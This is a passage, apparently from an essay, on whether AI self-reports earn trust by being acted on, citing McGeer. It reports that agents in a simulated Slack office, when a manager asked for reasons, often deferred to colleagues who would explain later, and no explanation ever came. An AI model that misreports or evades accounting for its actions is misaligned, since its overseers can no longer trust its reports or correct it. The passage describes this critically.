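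A model's report could also earn trust in the way McGeer describes, if the model then acts on it. A model with no access to its own states might write "I'll run the tests before I change the code" and make the statement true by following it over the next twenty steps, which a user can watch. The agents in the Slack office would have done badly by that standard. When the manager pressed them for a reason, many replied that Alice or Carol would explain in person later, but the runs ended without that explanation.
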